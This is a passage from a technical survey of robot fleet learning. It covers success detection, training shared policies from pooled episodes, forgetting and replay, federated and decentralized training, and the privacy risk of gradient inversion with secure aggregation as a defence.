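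Human reviewers can estimate a detector's real error rates by checking a random sample of episodes, but this can take many labels. With the example detector and a policy that succeeds 95% of the time, only about 1.1% of passed episodes are failures, so someone who reviews 200 of them will find about two. When time is limited, it is better to review every flagged failure, or about 88 episodes in 1,000. This removes the false alarms, but the 10 failures that the detector missed stay in the data as successes. Reviewers also can't always judge success from video. In Chen's set of 200 community clips, the human reviewer marked 65 as unclear. An audit therefore needs an "unclear" category, and preferably a second camera angle or someone in the room.

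Running several detectors can be cheap. Chen estimates that computing for RoboJev costs 19 cents per 1,000 episodes. At that rate, a day's episodes from the 96-robot fleet would cost less than $2, excluding video handling. But combining detectors helped only slightly in FailBench, where a majority vote of the three best reached 78%, against 76% for the best one alone. On assembly tasks, the vote reached only 55%. Eleven of the 13 detectors got the same 59 attempts wrong, and the other two called almost everything a failure. Cropping the image to the area that decides the outcome added 2.3 points, about as much as voting. It corrected 223 errors but introduced 160 new ones.

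A force sensor may register that a plug has clicked into place when the camera view is blocked. Four of the sources in FailBench include force or sound recordings, but the detectors did not use them, so the benchmark doesn't show how much they would help. Such sensors also add cost to every robot in the fleet. A robot's own reports of success still need to be checked. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) found that, in simulation, 47.6% of the successes a robot reported on a transfer task and 31.8% of those on an insertion task were failures. The simulation deliberately varied friction and object positions, so these rates are not estimates for a real fleet.

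Some failures become obvious only later, such as when a phone has not charged by morning or a customer returns a package. These outcomes can be used to label the robot's earlier episodes, much as later frames are used to label earlier ones. Such labels are hard to game by positioning the gripper so that the task only looks complete. But the fleet may have been retrained several times before a complaint arrives, and someone has to match the complaint to the right episode.

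A detector is well calibrated if about 80% of the episodes it rates 80% likely to succeed do succeed. For RoboJev, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates was 3.2 percentage points on the familiar robot setup and 14.8 points on the unfamiliar ones, where it often underestimated the chance of success. A new policy can also change what failures look like. After each release, the operator should label a fresh sample, measure both error rates again and adjust the threshold if necessary. More frequent releases therefore require more labeling.

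So far, people have judged outcomes in the larger research fleets. In the 16-robot study by Wang and colleagues, trained evaluators scored each step of the long tasks 1 for a clean success, 0.5 for a success with a minor flaw or one retry, and 0 for a failure. Training used success and failure labels, but the paper does not specify who assigned them.

In the 96-robot study, the operators who labeled the episodes were already there to reset the scene and watch for safety, so each label probably took little extra effort. But the whole fleet needed about 24 labels a minute, and 1,000 robots working at the same pace would need about 250. The robots also stopped for an hour while the operators had lunch.

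## Training one shared policy from pooled experience

Suppose three robots brew tea with the same policy, and each uploads one episode. The first serves the tea without trouble. The second works well for three minutes and then knocks over a cup. The third is about to pour hot water beside the pot when a person takes over, corrects the arm and lets the robot finish. Correct labels would mark two episodes as successes and one as a failure, but they would not show which movements the next policy should repeat. Training methods differ mainly in how they identify those movements.

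### Four ways to learn from the same episodes

The simplest method trains the policy to imitate successful episodes. This makes every movement in those episodes more likely, including any fumbling. The method ignores failed episodes, even one in which the robot worked well for three minutes before spilling something.

*HG-DAgger* imitates human corrections. HG stands for "human-gated", meaning that the person decides when to take over. In the older DAgger method, a person supplied the right actions without being fully in control of the machine. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued in *HG-DAgger* that this was less safe and that people gave worse corrections when the machine seemed to lag behind them. Their method did better than DAgger and plain imitation in simulated and real driving.

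HG-DAgger would learn mainly from the few seconds of the rescue in the tea episodes. Those seconds are valuable because they start from a mistake this policy makes, but they are also noisy. *Learning from Fleet Experience* trained on a one-second stretch only if the person controlled all of it, and skipped the moments just after each takeover, when people hesitate or move the arm abruptly.

*RECAP*, from Physical Intelligence, grades the individual movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, first trained a value model $V$ to predict, from the camera images, how many time steps remain until success. The *advantage* of a stretch of $N$ steps compares the predictions before and after it:

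$$A_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} r_i + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t).$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes, $V$ is minus the expected number of remaining steps, and each step has a reward of $r_i = -1$. A failed episode ends with a large extra penalty. For example, with time measured in seconds, if the model predicts 60 more seconds of work and ten seconds later predicts 40, the robot has made 20 seconds of progress in 10, so the advantage is +10. If the second prediction is 65 seconds instead, the advantage is −15.

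Training attaches the text "Advantage: positive" to movements above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" to the others, so good movements from before the spill can still be marked positive. The policy learns from all of them. At work, the robot always receives the positive text, which steers it towards better movements. RECAP marks every human correction as positive, although Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts do not correct consistently. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

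*Reinforcement learning with a critic* can suggest improvements that no recorded episode contains. A critic $Q(s,a)$ estimates how well an episode will turn out if the robot makes movement $a$ in situation $s$. RECAP can grade only movements that a robot or person has already made. A critic takes the movement as an input, so it can also score slightly different ones. Its estimates are least reliable for those movements, because there are no data to check them against.

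### Practice compared with more demonstrations

AGIBOT's *SOP* system connects the fleet to the central learner and works with more than one of these methods. In its main experiment, four robots restocked shelves, three folded laundry and three assembled boxes, and all ten trained one policy for three hours. With HG-DAgger, the policy succeeded in 94% of restocking trials, 96% of laundry trials and 98% of box trials. RECAP did less well in the same system, and the gap was widest on restocking. The suggested reason is that a value model does not cover so many different products well. About 70% of the products used for testing also came up in a typical practice session, so the restocking score partly reflects performance on familiar goods.

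*SOP* also compared practice with extra demonstrations. For a policy pretrained on half the usual data, another 80 hours of human demonstrations raised the success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of practice with corrections raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. This part of the study used at most four robots, so the practice came to no more than 12 robot-hours. Unlike the demonstrations, which showed the task done well, the practice recorded the policy's own mistakes and how to recover from them. Pretraining still mattered, since policies that started with more pretraining data also had higher success rates after practice.

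### Learning while Deploying, step by step

Wang and colleagues used the *SOP* infrastructure for reinforcement learning with a critic. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Fill an *offline buffer*, a fixed store of earlier recordings. It held 652.5 hours: 336.6 of demonstrations, 128 of attempts by older policies and 187.9 of "play", in which people deliberately explored ways to fail.
2. Train a policy by imitation on the demonstrations, and keep a frozen copy of it as a reference.
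3. Train the critic on the whole buffer, including the failures, and use it to improve the policy before the fleet starts work.
4. Run the policy on 16 robots. Four restocked shelves, and three worked on each of four longer tasks: brewing tea, making juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes. Their episodes, with any human interventions, go into an *online buffer*.
5. Continue training on roughly equal amounts of data from the two buffers, and send the robots a new policy every 50 training steps.

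The critic learns by moving its estimate towards a target:

$$y = r_t + \gamma^{H}\,\mathrm{Quant}_{\tau}\big(V(s_{t+H})\big).$$

The policy issues one second of movement at a time, or $H = 30$ time steps. The reward $r_t$ is essentially 1 if the episode succeeds during that second and 0 otherwise. For most of a four-minute task, the target therefore depends only on the estimated value of the situation one second later. A success first raises the estimate for the last second, then for the second before it, and so on back to the start. To speed this up in offline training, the team passed values back ten seconds at a time on long tasks. The estimates can also connect different episodes. If the robot that spilled the tea had earlier reached a situation from which others usually finished, its movements up to that point get a high score.

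The factor $\gamma = 0.9999$ slightly reduces the value of success for each time step of delay. Certain success is worth 0.41 if it is five minutes away and 0.58 if it is three minutes away, so the critic also assigns higher values to faster success.

$V(s)$ is the distribution, rather than the usual average, of the critic's scores for all the movements in the data for situation $s$. Suppose robots have gripped a teapot in ten ways from the same position, with eight grips scoring 0.3 and two scoring 0.8. The average is 0.4, but a robot that can choose its grip should do better. The quantile $\mathrm{Quant}_\tau$ is the lowest score such that at least a fraction $\tau$ of the movements score at or below it. It is 0.3 for $\tau = 0.6$ and 0.8 for $\tau = 0.9$.

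Wang and colleagues set the base value of the quantile $\tau$ to 0.6 offline and 0.9 once the robots were practicing. A high quantile can pick out a movement that the critic has overrated. To limit this, they lowered $\tau$ where the distribution was spread out and trained two critics, using the lower score.

Training then uses the critic's scores to update the policy. The VLA is *flow-based*, meaning it refines random numbers into a second of arm movement over several small steps. The critic's gradient, $\nabla_a Q(s,a)$, gives the direction to adjust the finished movement to raise its score, for example by tilting the pot a little later. Sending this signal back through every refinement step of a large network takes a lot of computation and makes training unstable.

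A technique called *adjoint matching* avoids the problem. The frozen policy generates a movement, the critic supplies the gradient at the end, and a calculation back along the frozen policy's path turns it into a small correction for each refinement step. The live policy learns each correction much as it would learn from an ordinary example. In the ideal case, the result is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda},$$

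where $\pi_\beta$ is the frozen policy. With $\lambda = 2$, the value used on the robots, a movement with a score of 1 gains a factor of only $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ over a movement with a score of 0. That is a gentle push for one second of movement, but a four-minute task has about 240 of them.

The fleet practiced for four hours, which gave about 60 robot-hours of data. The scores below are averages over tasks.

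| Training | Four restocking tasks | Four long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Learning while Deploying, offline only | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Learning while Deploying, with practice | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The long-task scores are averages over the steps of a task, with half credit for a flawed step, so a score of 0.91 does not mean that 91% of episodes succeeded. If each step of a seven-step task failed independently 9% of the time, about 52% of episodes would have no failed steps.

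The methods in the table trained under different conditions, which makes their scores harder to compare. Wang and colleagues trained their own method on all 652.5 hours of earlier recordings, including play data that the other methods could not use. RECAP had twice as much new robot time, but it trained on that data in batches, and the team had adapted it from single tasks to eight at once. The best choice among the simpler methods also depends on the task. HG-DAgger scored 0.90 on packing shoes, against RECAP's 0.70, but 0.60 on tea, against 0.84 for RECAP and 0.64 for imitation alone.

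A more controlled test changed only the value distribution, replacing it with a single weighted average. The long-task score after practice fell from 0.91 to 0.78, about as much as practice had added. But the advantage of using a distribution may not carry over to other systems. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) found that critics predicting a distribution of values scaled poorly when a simulated robot learned many tasks. They suspect this happened because outcomes vary too much between tasks. The two designs also differ, since Wang and colleagues used a distribution for the value of a situation but a single number for the value of each movement.

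### Using failures to choose which successes to repeat

Training a critic for a large VLA is complicated. *Learning from Fleet Experience* presents Collective Experience Learning, which uses only imitation and uses failures to determine which successes to imitate most. It starts from a policy trained first on demonstrations, which gave 36.3% average success on five tasks, and then with HG-DAgger, which raised the average to 81.0%. After that, people reset the scenes and labeled the outcomes but gave no corrections.

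1. Successful episodes go into a shared buffer. From each failure, the system keeps a clip of up to three seconds. The clip stops a third of a second before the end of the recording, because the operator may have ended the episode late.
2. A frozen copy of the policy's vision network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the system adds the positions of the robot's joints.
3. The system slides the clip along every successful episode to find the closest match. It allows for differences in speed by moving one or two frames ahead in the success for each frame of the clip.
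4. It keeps the best match from each of the ten closest episodes and adds a second of recording on either side.
5. Movements inside these stretches gain priority, and training samples them more often. Each new search multiplies the old priorities by 0.88, so a boost halves after five or six further searches.
6. The policy trains on the sampled movements by ordinary imitation, and the robots receive the new version.

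In the 16-robot test on phone packaging, the success rate was 86.7% with the extra second on either side and 57.5% without it. A likely reason for the difference is that the policy needs to see how a robot gets into a good position and what it does next.

The success rate averaged 97.3% over the five tasks, each with its largest fleet. On phone packaging, the 96-robot policy succeeded 98.3% of the time, while six people steering the robots by hand averaged 75%, with individual rates from 25% to 95%. Imitation can therefore produce a policy that beats the average human operator if it copies mostly good attempts. But it cannot produce a movement that is missing from the buffer. If no robot has recovered from a certain kind of slip, the search will find no recovery to copy.

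### When retrieval is guaranteed to help

The paper also proves that this kind of retrieval helps under certain conditions. Let $J$ be the probability of success and $\theta_0$ the current policy's parameters. One training update that samples successes evenly gives $\theta_{\text{even}}$, and an update of the same step size $\eta$ with retrieval gives $\theta_{\text{ret}}$. If $\eta$ is small enough, then

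$$J(\theta_{\text{ret}}) > J(\theta_{\text{even}}) > J(\theta_0),$$

$$J(\theta_{\text{ret}}) - J(\theta_0) \ge \eta\,(\mu + \kappa) - \tfrac{1}{2} L\,\eta^2 \lVert G \rVert^2.$$

Here $\mu$ is the benefit of imitating successes, and $\kappa$ is the extra benefit of retrieval. The last term accounts for the step being too large. In that term, $G$ is the direction of the update and $L$ is a limit on how quickly the slope of $J$ can change.

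The proof treats a task as a chain of stages. If stage $k$ fails with probability $\phi_k$ once the robot reaches it, the probability of completing the task is $J = \prod_k (1-\phi_k)$, and the benefit of imitating a success at that stage is proportional to $\phi_k^2$. One factor of $\phi_k$ appears because fixing a reliable stage adds little to overall success, and the other because imitating another success at a stage the policy nearly always gets right changes the policy little.

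If a task has two stages that fail 5% and 20% of the time, a success at the harder stage is worth 16 times as much for training as a success at the easier one. If retrieval samples the harder stage three times as often as the easier one, the first-order benefit is 44% larger than with even sampling.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- All the successes come from the current policy.
- The stages are independent, and each has its own adjustable parameter.
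- Training changes how often a stage succeeds but not the mix of successful movements within it.
- Retrieval never gives a stage less weight than one that fails less often, and for at least one such pair it gives the less reliable stage more.

A real fleet breaks some of the theorem's assumptions. One network controls every stage, so training on the lid of a box may disturb how the robot places the cable. The buffer also contains successes from older policies. The assumption about retrieval can fail because the clip used for the search comes from the end of the episode. If a badly placed charger later stops the lid from closing, the search will probably return examples of closing lids rather than placing chargers. The theorem covers just one update. For repeated training, the best evidence is the experiment in which success fell to 64.2% without retrieval.

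### Small fleets can make the policy worse

The researchers repeated the training with different numbers of robots. Each percentage below comes from 120 trials on two robots that had supplied no training data.

| Task | Start | 4 robots | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone packaging | 79.2 | 50.8 | 70.8 | 86.7 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 98.3 |
| Stool assembly | 81.7 | – | 75.0 | 92.5 | 93.3 | – | – |
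| Phone charging | 60.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 | 97.5 | – | – | – |
| Clothes folding | 85.8 | 83.3 | 94.2 | 98.3 | – | – | – |
| Flower arrangement | 98.3 | 96.7 | 99.2 | 99.2 | – | – | – |

With four robots, training lowered success on phone packaging by 28 percentage points. On phone charging, training with two robots lowered success from 60.0% to 40.0%, but training with four raised it to 90.0%. The paper suggests that a small fleet does not collect enough varied successes to match its failures. Another possible cause is that the buffer started empty, without the original demonstrations or corrections, so nothing in the training data helped the policy retain what it had learned from them.

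Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets had more data. The table does not show whether four robots working 24 times as long would match 96. The last gain on phone packaging, from 114 successes to 118, could be due to chance.

HG-DAgger did not keep improving as the fleet grew. On stool assembly, it reached 80.0% with both four and eight robots but only 63.3% with 16, possibly because the operators could not watch that many robots closely enough to step in at the right moments.

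### Forgetting and replay

A network can lose an old skill when it learns a new one, because both skills use the same parameters. Researchers call this *forgetting*, and in a fleet it would make every robot worse at the old skill. The usual remedy is *replay*, training on old recordings alongside new ones.

Korniak and colleagues measured forgetting directly, in simulation. They started with a VLA that succeeded about 30% of the time at picking up household objects. They trained it on between 1 and 144 tasks, with ten rounds of 20 episodes per task, and then tested it on objects and rooms outside the training set. After training on a single task, it did worse on unfamiliar objects than it had before training.

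With more training tasks, the methods that used a critic began to improve the robot's performance on tasks it had never practiced. The gains reached 58 percentage points for familiar objects in new rooms and 39 points for new objects. Imitating successful attempts gave much smaller gains. Practice with many objects also helped in new rooms, but practice in many rooms hardly helped with new objects. For a fleet operator, this suggests that adding a greater variety of jobs improves general skill more than doing the same job at more sites.

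Average scores can hide forgetting. After training on 144 tasks, the policy that learned from a critic picked up wine bottles only 12% of the time. When Korniak and colleagues left the policy unchanged and used a critic only to choose the best of 32 proposed movements, the robot succeeded 44% of the time.

The real-robot studies protect old skills in different ways. *SOP* gives each task an equal share of the training data. Within a task, the share of new recordings is

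$$\omega_{\text{new}} = \frac{e^{\alpha \ell_{\text{new}}}}{e^{\alpha \ell_{\text{new}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{old}}}},$$

where $\ell_{\text{new}}$ and $\ell_{\text{old}}$ are the policy's recent errors on new and old recordings, and $\alpha > 1$ favors the new ones. The share rises when the policy fits new recordings badly, but it always stays between 20% and 80%. Amin and colleagues start each round again from the original pretrained model and train it on all the data collected for the task so far. This stops small changes from building up over successive rounds, but it repeats work that earlier rounds had already done.

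Besides mixing the two buffers equally, Wang and colleagues froze the part of the VLA that processes images and language while the robots practiced, and trained only the part that generates movements. Simulations by Korniak and colleagues suggest that this limits improvement on the practiced tasks. When their policy imitated successes on 64 tasks, results on those tasks were more than 12 points better after training the whole network than after training the movement part alone. On unfamiliar objects, however, training the whole network lowered success by 10.6 points, while training the movement part alone lowered it by 2.2 points.

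Replay protects only skills that appear in the old recordings. *SOP* and Wang and colleagues tested their policies on the kinds of task they had trained them on, so their high scores do not show whether a robot can still do other things it learned in pretraining. *SOP* lists learning new skills without forgetting old ones as an open question.

### Old recordings and uneven robots

The policy that produced an episode may be out of date by the time the episode reaches the learner. In Wang and colleagues' system, an episode typically took 41 seconds to become available for training, and a new policy took 38 seconds to reach a robot. The offline buffer contains much older attempts.

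How much the age of the data matters depends on the training method. A successful pour remains a useful example after the policy has changed, but an old failure may lead training to correct a mistake that the policy no longer makes. RECAP's value model learns from a mixture of human data and data from earlier policies, so it may rate a situation as very likely to end in failure because older versions failed there, even if the current one usually recovers.

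*Learning from Fleet Experience* handles this by discarding older successes. Its buffer holds about 25 phone-packaging episodes per robot, and each robot completed about 100 in the day's session. This keeps the examples recent, but a rare recovery recorded in the morning may be deleted by the afternoon. Keeping everything would preserve that recovery, along with many examples of outdated behavior. None of these studies tested how long a fleet should keep its recordings.

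Robots of the same model also behave differently. During the 96-robot session, two robots succeeded in most of their episodes while two others failed in most of theirs, and the number of episodes per robot ranged from 45 to 222. A buffer that accepts only successes will therefore tend to contain more data from the robots that already do well. Even so, training on pooled data can narrow the differences. One HG-DAgger policy for phone charging succeeded in 43 of 60 trials on one test robot and 28 of 60 on the other. After Collective Experience Learning with 16 robots, the new policy succeeded in 58 and 59.

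### Customers, months of use and safety

The practice sessions in the AGIBOT studies lasted between three and eight hours. *SOP* reports that its policies folded laundry and assembled boxes for more than 36 hours without getting worse. RECAP came closest to ordinary use. Its robots made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. These runs show that the policies can keep working, but because paying customers will not reset a scene or label an episode every four minutes, they do not measure how well a fleet would serve them.

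None of the studies retrained a fleet over months of gripper wear, new products and dozens of policy versions. If each version lost a little of an old skill, an eight-hour session might not reveal it. Even the best result, 118 successes in 120 trials, leaves many failures at scale. The true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 6%. At the observed rate and the 96-robot fleet's pace of 24 episodes a minute, one of the robots would fail about every two and a half minutes.

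The studies mainly scored task completion, and some also measured speed. Wang and colleagues cut the average time for a long task by about 24 seconds, which they attribute to less hesitation and fewer retries. But a policy that saved time by moving faster near someone's hand could get the same scores. The studies did not use injuries, near misses or contact forces as outcomes, and Wang and colleagues list the lack of explicit safety modeling as a limitation of their method.

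## Federated and decentralized learning: sharing model updates instead of recordings

The training methods described so far need the robots' recordings in one place. In *federated learning*, the recordings stay on the robot or at the site where it works. Each robot trains its own copy of the policy and sends only the new weights (the numbers inside the neural network) to a server, which combines them into one policy. This could suit homes and factories whose owners do not want video leaving the building.

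### Federated averaging

The standard method is *federated averaging*, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* with mobile phones in mind. The participating machines are called *clients*. One round works as follows.

1. The server sends the current weights $\theta^{r-1}$ to the clients.
2. Each client $k$ trains on its own $n_k$ samples, which gives it new weights $\theta_k$.
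3. Each client sends $\theta_k$ and $n_k$ to the server.
4. The server averages the weights, giving clients with more data more influence:

$$\theta^{r} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_k, \qquad n = \sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k.$$

Clients can train for many steps between exchanges. With this approach, McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds than a method that exchanges results after every step. However, the clients' copies of the model diverge between exchanges.

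Suppose two robots have to grasp a mug. Technicians set the zero point of their wrist joints differently, so robot A must turn its wrist to +50° and robot B to −50°. The policy computes the angle as $b + wx$, where $x$ is +1 if the camera shows A's kitchen and −1 if it shows B's. Setting $b = 0$ and $w = 50$ would give both robots the correct angle. Both robots start training from $b = w = 0$ and have the same amount of data.

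- Robot A trains until $b + w = 50$. Gradient descent changes both numbers equally, so it ends at $b = 25$, $w = 25$.
- Robot B trains until $b - w = -50$ and ends at $b = -25$, $w = 25$.
- The average is $b = 0$, $w = 25$, which gives +25° for A and −25° for B.

Averaging two policies that were each exactly right at home produces one that is 25° off for both robots. If A had three times as much data as B, the average would be 12.5° off for A and 37.5° off for B. With equal data, each further round halves the error, leaving about 6° after the third. Training on the pooled recordings would find the right values without repeated averaging. But if the kitchens looked the same on camera, no single policy would work for both robots, however the operator trained it.

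### What it costs to send an update

A policy with 3 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 6 GB. That is the size of nearly four uncompressed phone-packaging episodes from *Learning from Fleet Experience*, or about 15 minutes of one robot's work. A home connection uploading at 20 megabits per second would need 40 minutes to send the policy each round.

Most recent systems therefore send an *adapter*, a small trainable correction to a policy whose own weights stay fixed. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), represents the change to a large weight matrix as the product $BA$ of two thin matrices. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix and a rank of 16, this takes 65,536 numbers instead of 4.2 million. An adapter with 1% of the policy's parameters is 60 MB and uploads in 24 seconds.

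Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured how sending adapters instead of full model updates affects performance. With π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, a full update was 7.24 GB and an adapter 0.24 GB. Both reached 97.5% success in simulation, though the adapter lagged by about 20 rounds. With SmolVLA, a much smaller model with far less pretraining, the adapter scored 20 points lower than full updates.

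Over 100 rounds, each π0.5 client would upload 724 GB of full updates or 24 GB of adapters. The adapters would take up as much data as recordings of about 15 phone-packaging episodes, or an hour of work, and the full updates as much as recordings of about 30 hours. Federated learning saves bandwidth only if the robot would otherwise have uploaded more data than that in recordings.

Averaging adapters can also distort their corrections. If one robot has $B = 4$ and $A = 1$ and another has $B = 1$ and $A = 4$, both have a correction of 4, but averaging the parts separately gives $2.5 \times 2.5 = 6.25$. *Co-VLA* (Li, Er and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem by penalizing each client for moving away from the shared weights and keeping a running record of the disagreement. *RoboFL* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the adapters separate. Its server installs each one as an "expert" and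 trains a router to select experts for each input.

### Exchanging with neighbors and merging policies

Machines can also learn together without a central server. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2021), in *Decentralized Federated Learning*, analyzed a scheme in which each machine alternates between several local training steps and several exchanges with its neighbors. More exchanges make the machines' models more alike but use more bandwidth. In a row of ten robots that communicate only with the robots next to them, it takes nine exchanges for what the first robot learns to reach the last. Liu and colleagues tested the scheme on small image-classification datasets, not on robots.

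*Policy merging* combines robots' networks after each has finished training separately. Simply averaging their weights tends to fail, because two networks can do the same thing with their internal units in a different order. For example, unit 1 might respond to handles on the left and unit 2 to handles on the right in one network, while a second network has them the other way round. Averaging these networks produces two identical units that cannot tell left from right.

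*Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents Fleet-Merge, which reorders each policy's units to match a common reference before averaging the policies. It finds the best reordering using each robot's own data, so the recordings stay where they are. With repeated merging during training, one policy learned 50 simulated manipulation tasks. Performance fell gradually when the robots merged less often, and it did not exceed that of training on pooled data.

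The order of the units matters less when every robot starts from the same pretrained VLA and changes it only slightly. Later work on merging VLAs has concentrated on keeping skills compatible:

- *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) blends a fine-tuned policy with the original to preserve its general skills. Merging only the language-model part was often enough.
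- *Train Together or Merge Later?* (2026) preserves a common action interface while each skill trains separately, so that the policies fit together afterwards.
- *GeoMerge-OPD* (2026) adds a repair step after merging, in which the single-task policies act as teachers and correct the merged policy in situations that it gets into itself.

### Keeping part of the policy local

If two robots need different wrist angles, they can share what they have in common and each keep its own correction, which is called *personalization*. *FedVLA* (Miao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) averages only the middle of the network across clients, while each client keeps its own versions of the parts that read the sensors and produce the movements.

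Duan and colleagues found that sharing only part of a model helps mainly when averaging harms performance. When SmolVLA's clients shared the vision and language part and kept the movement part local, the success rate rose from 75.3% to 85.8%. Partial sharing made almost no difference for π0.5, and for GR00T N1.7, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, the best split lowered the success rate from 91.0% to 86.3%.

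The server's copy, without any client's local part, succeeded in 0% of trials. A new robot would therefore have no working policy until it trained its own local part, so the fleet would lose one of its main benefits.

### How close federated training comes to central training

The largest experiment by number of clients is simulated. In *FLAME* (2025), Bou Betran, Longhini and colleagues gave each of 400 clients its own lighting, textures and camera position, and trained 20 of them in each round. Federated averaging succeeded 84% of the time at closing a box and 24% at sliding a block to a target, but never at fitting a square onto a peg or scooping with a spatula. They did not compare this with central training, so the failures may be due more to the small network and the precise movements than to averaging. Adding clients improved the results, but training for more than 25 passes over the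 local data in each round made them worse, perhaps because each copy of the model became too specialized in its own surroundings.

Later studies did compare the two. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Study | Clients | Test | Federated | Central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | 4 | 4 tasks, simulated | 63.3 | 65.0 |
| Miao and colleagues | 4 | 4 tasks, real arm | 63.3 | 63.4 |
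| Duan and colleagues, π0.5 | 8 | 40 tasks, simulated | 97.5 | 97.0 |
| Duan and colleagues, π0.5 | 2 | 6 tasks, real arms at two sites | 55.0 | 70.8 |
| Duan and colleagues, π0.5 | 3 | 6 tasks, real arms at three sites | 43.3 | 67.8 |
| Li, Er and colleagues | 4 | 4 tasks, real arm | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 | 50 tasks, simulated | 83.1 | 81.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4 | 8 tasks, simulated | 41.3 | 52.8 |
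| Zhang and colleagues | 4 | 6 tasks, real arm | 59.2 | 46.9 |

Federated training did well on real hardware in studies where the clients had different tasks but the test used a single arm. Each client in those studies was a portion of a dataset, and Miao and colleagues trained all of their clients on one workstation. When Duan and colleagues collected demonstrations on separate arms at separate sites, central training outperformed federated training by 15.8 and 24.5 points.

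The reason is probably similar to the one in the mug example. All the arms were the same model, but the wrist angles recorded at two of the sites differed by about 102° on average and did not overlap. The federated policy usually reached the right cube but then failed to grip it firmly or place it precisely. Cameras, lighting and operators also differed between sites, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of calibration, but a real fleet would have all of these differences too.

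The two cases in which federated training clearly beat central training on a real arm call for some caution. Li, Er and colleagues' clients together processed four times as many training samples as the central baseline, and federated training succeeded in 159 of 160 trials, compared with 155 for the baseline. Zhang and colleagues' server also trained on its own task data in every round, so their system was only partly federated.

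Pretraining seems to matter more than the averaging formula. In Duan and colleagues' simulations, federated training scored 5.8 points lower than central training for GR00T and 14.8 points lower for SmolVLA. SmolVLA had about 100 hours of pretraining data, compared with more than 10,000 for π0.5. A well-pretrained policy needs only small changes, so the clients' copies stay similar enough to average. Two averaging methods designed for clients with different data were more complex than plain averaging but did slightly worse.

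Federated training had one notable advantage, which appeared when the simulator swapped the positions of objects. The federated π0.5 then succeeded 43.3% of the time, compared with 22.5% for the centrally trained one. Duan and colleagues suggest that each client memorized only its own layouts and that averaging canceled out much of this memorization.

Research on connected vehicles has looked closely at which cars should take part and where the computing should happen. A car that commutes on a motorway records few pedestrians, however many hours it drives. *Sense4FL* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore chooses vehicles by their likely routes, so that the combined data resemble what cars meet across the whole region. *FLAD* (Xiang, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) divides the training of a large driving model among cars, nearby computers and the cloud, because a car alone may lack the computing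 power. *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also treats onboard hardware, along with changing environments, as a limit on detection quality. The gaps measured on robot arms may not carry over to this work, because recognizing objects such as trucks does not depend on how the zero point of a robot's joint is set.

### What an update can reveal

Keeping recordings on the robot does not guarantee that they stay private. In a *gradient inversion attack*, the server starts with a guess at a training image, computes the update that the guess would have caused, and adjusts the guess until this matches the update $g$ that the client sent:

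$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\; d\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x),\, g\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $d$ measures how different two updates are. A match doesn't prove the guess is right, because different images can produce nearly the same update.

Sending a small adapter removes some of the information but not all. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct training images from adapter updates for an image-recognition network. Their server added trainable position markers to every layer, a change clients could easily mistake for an ordinary design choice. It also used an image generator trained on similar pictures. On images of 32 by 32 pixels, the markers cut the squared error of the reconstructions roughly tenfold. Most of these tests used updates computed from a single image.

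In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) found that reconstructing training images is improbable for modern image classifiers and object detectors in realistic configurations. For the most vulnerable standard model they tested on full-sized photographs, adding a second image to the batch defeated the attack.

The two results are compatible because Valadi and colleagues assumed a server that does not alter the model and has no image generator. A robot maker normally designs the model and owns plenty of similar images, so it is closer to Badiya and colleagues' attacker. But a robot's update usually mixes far more data. In *Co-VLA*'s real-arm experiment, each client trained for 100 steps on 64 samples at a time before sending anything. A reconstruction of a robot's experience must also be physically possible, and *Gradient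 Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that image-style attacks can produce ones that are not.

Even when an attacker cannot rebuild a picture, an update might reveal that a home contains a cot or a wheelchair. Valadi and colleagues leave these subtler leaks as an open question. They also describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a shared model. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the weights might expose sensitive information, and the project was not extended.

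### Hiding individual updates

*Secure aggregation* lets the server compute the total of all updates without seeing any individual update. Suppose robot A's update is 3, robot B's is 5, and the two agree on a secret random number, 100. A adds it and sends 103, B subtracts it and sends −95, and the server adds the two to get the correct total of 8. In a larger group, each robot shares a different secret number with each of several others. If a robot loses its connection halfway, its random numbers don't cancel, so practical versions need a way to recover.

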